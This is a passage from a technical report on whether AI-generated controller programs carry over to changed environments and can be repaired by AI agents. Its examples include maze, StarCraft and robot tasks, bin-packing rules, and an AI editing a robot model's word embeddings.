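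### Were the programs tested in changed environments?

Researchers mostly didn't test these AI-written programs in changed environments. Guo and colleagues tested only the original landing task. Ahmed and colleagues didn't run their Atari programs on altered games, although Blüml and colleagues had published over 200 variations.

The Pong program is short enough that a reader can predict how some changes would affect it. It reads only the ball and its own paddle, so an opponent that stands still can't mislead it as one misled PPO. A slower paddle might make it miss, because looking five steps ahead may not leave enough time to reach the ball.

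In Flappy Bird, a bird has to flap through gaps between pipes. Ahmed and colleagues tested three programs written for the original game under eight changes to its physics and layout. All three survived to the 20,000-step limit with stronger gravity, added drag, gravity that increased partway through, or a narrower gap.

When a program failed, the researchers refitted its constants without calling the language model. This usually helped and often restored full survival, but not when gravity pointed upwards, which requires a different program. This is good evidence that some AI-written programs carry over to changed environments, though the test covers one simple game and the researchers didn't test a neural policy under the same changes.

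Programs can also adjust themselves if the search rewards it. Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, evolved programs for a simulated four-legged robot by random mutation and selection, with no language model. At a random moment in each run, all the motors in one leg stopped working, and no sensor reported the fault. The best program from 20 searches kept the robot upright whichever leg failed, though it had trouble moving forward without the front left one. A plain neural network could handle failure in only one particular leg, and a recurrent network could not handle failure in any of them.

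The program could adapt because it had a memory that lasted through the run and because the search had included broken legs. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, Kelly and colleagues also evolved programs in an environment that never changed. Those programs did not adapt when the track tilted or the motor's strength changed, and neither did recurrent networks trained the same way. When training included changes, the programs handled sudden changes better than the recurrent networks did, but the best recurrent network did at least as well as the programs with gradual ones. Neural policies have since caught up in some respects. For example, LocoFormer coped with a locked knee, which its training had not included.

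A program chosen by its score in one environment can overfit, just as a network can. The clearest evidence comes from bin packing, which has the same structure as a control task, though it isn't one in the usual sense. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin before the next arrives. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) had a language model evolve such rules on five sets of items drawn from one distribution of sizes, then tested them on others. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

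| Rule | Uniform sizes | Lognormal sizes | Exponential sizes | Average of five distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestFit (hand-written) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| EoH (evolved on one distribution) | 5.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| ReEvo (evolved on one distribution) | 5.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| EoH-S (evolved on 128 varied sets) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| RAISE (evolved against hard cases) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

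BestFit puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The rules evolved on a single distribution beat it on lognormal sizes but wasted far more space on the other distributions. The remedies in the last two rows also work for neural policies. EoH-S varies the training conditions, and RAISE regularly searches for item sizes that the current best rule packs badly and adds them to the training sets it uses to score rules.

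Overfitting isn't inevitable. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) evolved eight rules for deciding what a computer should delete from a full cache, each on one recording of real requests. Every rule matched or beat 14 standard rules on the recording it was evolved on. Each one also beat every standard rule on 14% to 64% of all the recordings in the same collection, depending on the evolved rule. Beating all 14 at once is demanding, so even the lower figures don't indicate that performance collapsed on other recordings.

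However, they propose replacing rules when conditions change rather than aiming for rules that carry over. A monitoring system would detect the change and request a new rule, and the old one would keep running, though less well, until the replacement was ready.

### Repair by reading

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested how well an AI system can repair a controller without trial and error. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had written programs for grid mazes (MiniGrid) and for small battles in the game StarCraft, where each unit runs its own controller. The researchers then changed the task and gave the agent its old program, the environment's source code and a description of the new setting. The agent could revise the program once, but could not run the program or the environment.

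The table gives percentage success rates in the mazes and win rates in StarCraft. The last column is for networks that the researchers appear to have trained separately for each new setting.

| Task and change | Before the change | Old program, unchanged | After one revision | Network trained for the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with key and door, view cut from 7×7 to 5×5 cells | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
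| Maze with four rooms, same change | 100 | 1 | 99 | 3 |
| Maze with moving obstacles, same change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| Maze that requires memory, same change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| StarCraft, 3 against 5, shorter sight | 100 | 93 | 96 | 84 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9, shorter sight | 85 | 4 | 2 | 95 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9, longer sight | 85 | 98 | 71 | 97 |
| StarCraft, mixed armies of 8 and 9, shorter sight | 100 | 6 | 34 | 31 |

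Programs reused unchanged failed badly in the mazes, mostly because they misread the observation, a list of numbers that gets shorter when the view is smaller. A network with one input per number couldn't have run at all on the shorter list. The obstacle maze is a better test of the strategy itself, because the researchers could change its layout without changing the list. The old program succeeded in 84% of runs on a larger grid and in under 20% on two smaller grids with random starting positions. One revision restored success to 100% on all three grids.

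The StarCraft results are much weaker. When sight range was increased, the old program did well and the revision made it worse. Changing the number of soldiers stopped the program from running, and after a revision it won 94% of battles at 10 against 11, 14% at 5 against 6, and none at 27 against 30. The agent could make the code fit the new input every time, but it often couldn't work out good tactics for the new battle by reading alone.

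In the mazes, the comparison with retraining favors the programs because the network was trained with DQN, an old method that also failed in three of the four original mazes. A newer method, DreamerV3, reached 80% success in two of those three, after 400,000 steps in one and 3.1 million in the other. The researchers also don't report what happens if training continues from the old network's weights, which is the natural counterpart to editing an old program.

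The repairs used no steps in the environment. Zhang, Cui and colleagues don't report what the repairs cost in model use. Writing the original programs cost about $0.91 per task for the mazes and $17 for StarCraft, and a single revision should cost less.

The researchers also told the agent what had changed, which is often the hardest thing to find out. A repairer working on a real machine wouldn't get that help, and a worn motor or an icy road has no source code.

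Without source code, an AI system has to learn from trials, as in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026), where a robot pushes letter-shaped objects into position. A coding agent's first program succeeded 47.1% of the time, and a night of unsupervised revision raised this to 73.1%. The agent also adapted an existing hand-designed pushing controller to the varied letter shapes. Refining the code around the controller, without changing its algorithm, raised success from 90.2% to 97.2%.

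The review *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model retuned a two-jointed robot arm after sudden changes in the arm's dynamics and succeeded every time. It also warns that language models sometimes propose unstable actions or incorrect fixes.

Improvement after a revision doesn't prove that the AI system found the fault, since a second attempt may succeed by luck. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing repair with generating a new program and with repair based on feedback from a different run. Each method should get the same number of attempts and the same amount of model output. None of the repair results above includes both comparisons.

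Each repair also needs a safety check, which *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) proposes to automate. Before each run in a new environment, such as another building, a verifier tests the controller against a model of that environment. If the controller fails, the system picks another one, or a language model uses the verifier's feedback to write or repair one. The guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents the real environment.

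### Can an AI system repair a network too?

If AI systems could edit networks as easily as programs, code would lose much of its advantage in repair. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions. Astra could inspect and overwrite the weights and request a limited number of simulated runs, but it could not train the network.

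The robot could turn on a stove when told to in the usual words. Told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate. The network stores each word, or piece of a word, as a row of 2,048 numbers. GPT-6 Astra moved the rows for unfamiliar words towards those for familiar ones:

new row = (1 − α) · old row + α · (average of the familiar words' rows)

where α, between 0.5 and 1, sets how far the row moves. Changing 65 rows out of 257,152 raised success on 765 reworded instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit fixed 48 failures and caused 4 new ones. All of these were among the 335 instructions that contained an edited word. For the other 430, the network reads none of the edited rows, so the edit has no effect on them. Few repairs to a neural policy have side effects that are so easy to bound.

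This worked because the robot already had the skill and the wording had just failed to trigger it. In 13 further sessions on other robot problems, GPT-6 Astra chose not to edit the network in 12, and its edit in the other session brought no significant improvement. AI systems can therefore repair some faults in a network directly, but so far they can repair a much wider range of faults in code.

### Programs that nobody can read

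Code is easy to repair only if its assumptions are explicit, and in generated code they often aren't. The Flappy Bird program that Ahmed and colleagues print contains three conditions that don't affect what the bird does. A comment in their Pong program gives ten time steps where the code uses five. Both programs are small enough for a careful reader to sort out these problems.

The evolved program for the robot with the broken leg is harder. It has fewer than 40 lines, but many of them look like this:

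```
if s13 < s15: s5 = -0.920261 * s15
```

Kelly and colleagues found that the program reduces everything it senses to one of four states. A broken leg clearly disrupts the rhythm of those states, and they suspect that this disruption triggers the program's change in behaviour. They left a full explanation to later work. An engineer adapting the program to a heavier robot wouldn't know which number to change.

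Some generated controllers are written as code but store their behaviour in recorded examples, much as a network stores its behaviour in weights. For a simulated one-legged hopper, Codex had to work from recorded data without running the simulator. One of the programs it wrote chooses actions by comparing the robot's current state with 48,000 recorded states. Codex built a similar program for a two-legged walker and selected it for how well it predicted good recorded actions, but in at least 67 of 100 test runs the walker ended up behind its starting point.

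The approach is weakest on tasks that require precise continuous movement. On nine sets of recordings from simulated running and hopping robots, the programs averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for an established method of training networks on recordings.

Perception may be a more lasting obstacle. The Atari programs depended on other software to list the objects on the screen, and the maze programs received each cell's contents as numbers. Nobody has written a good rule for recognising a pedestrian in the pixels of a camera image, and a language model that can recognise one can't necessarily write down how. A practical robot would probably use a neural network to interpret camera images and a program to choose its actions. An AI system could then rewrite the program in minutes when the task changes, but if somebody moves the camera, the network may still need further training on new data.
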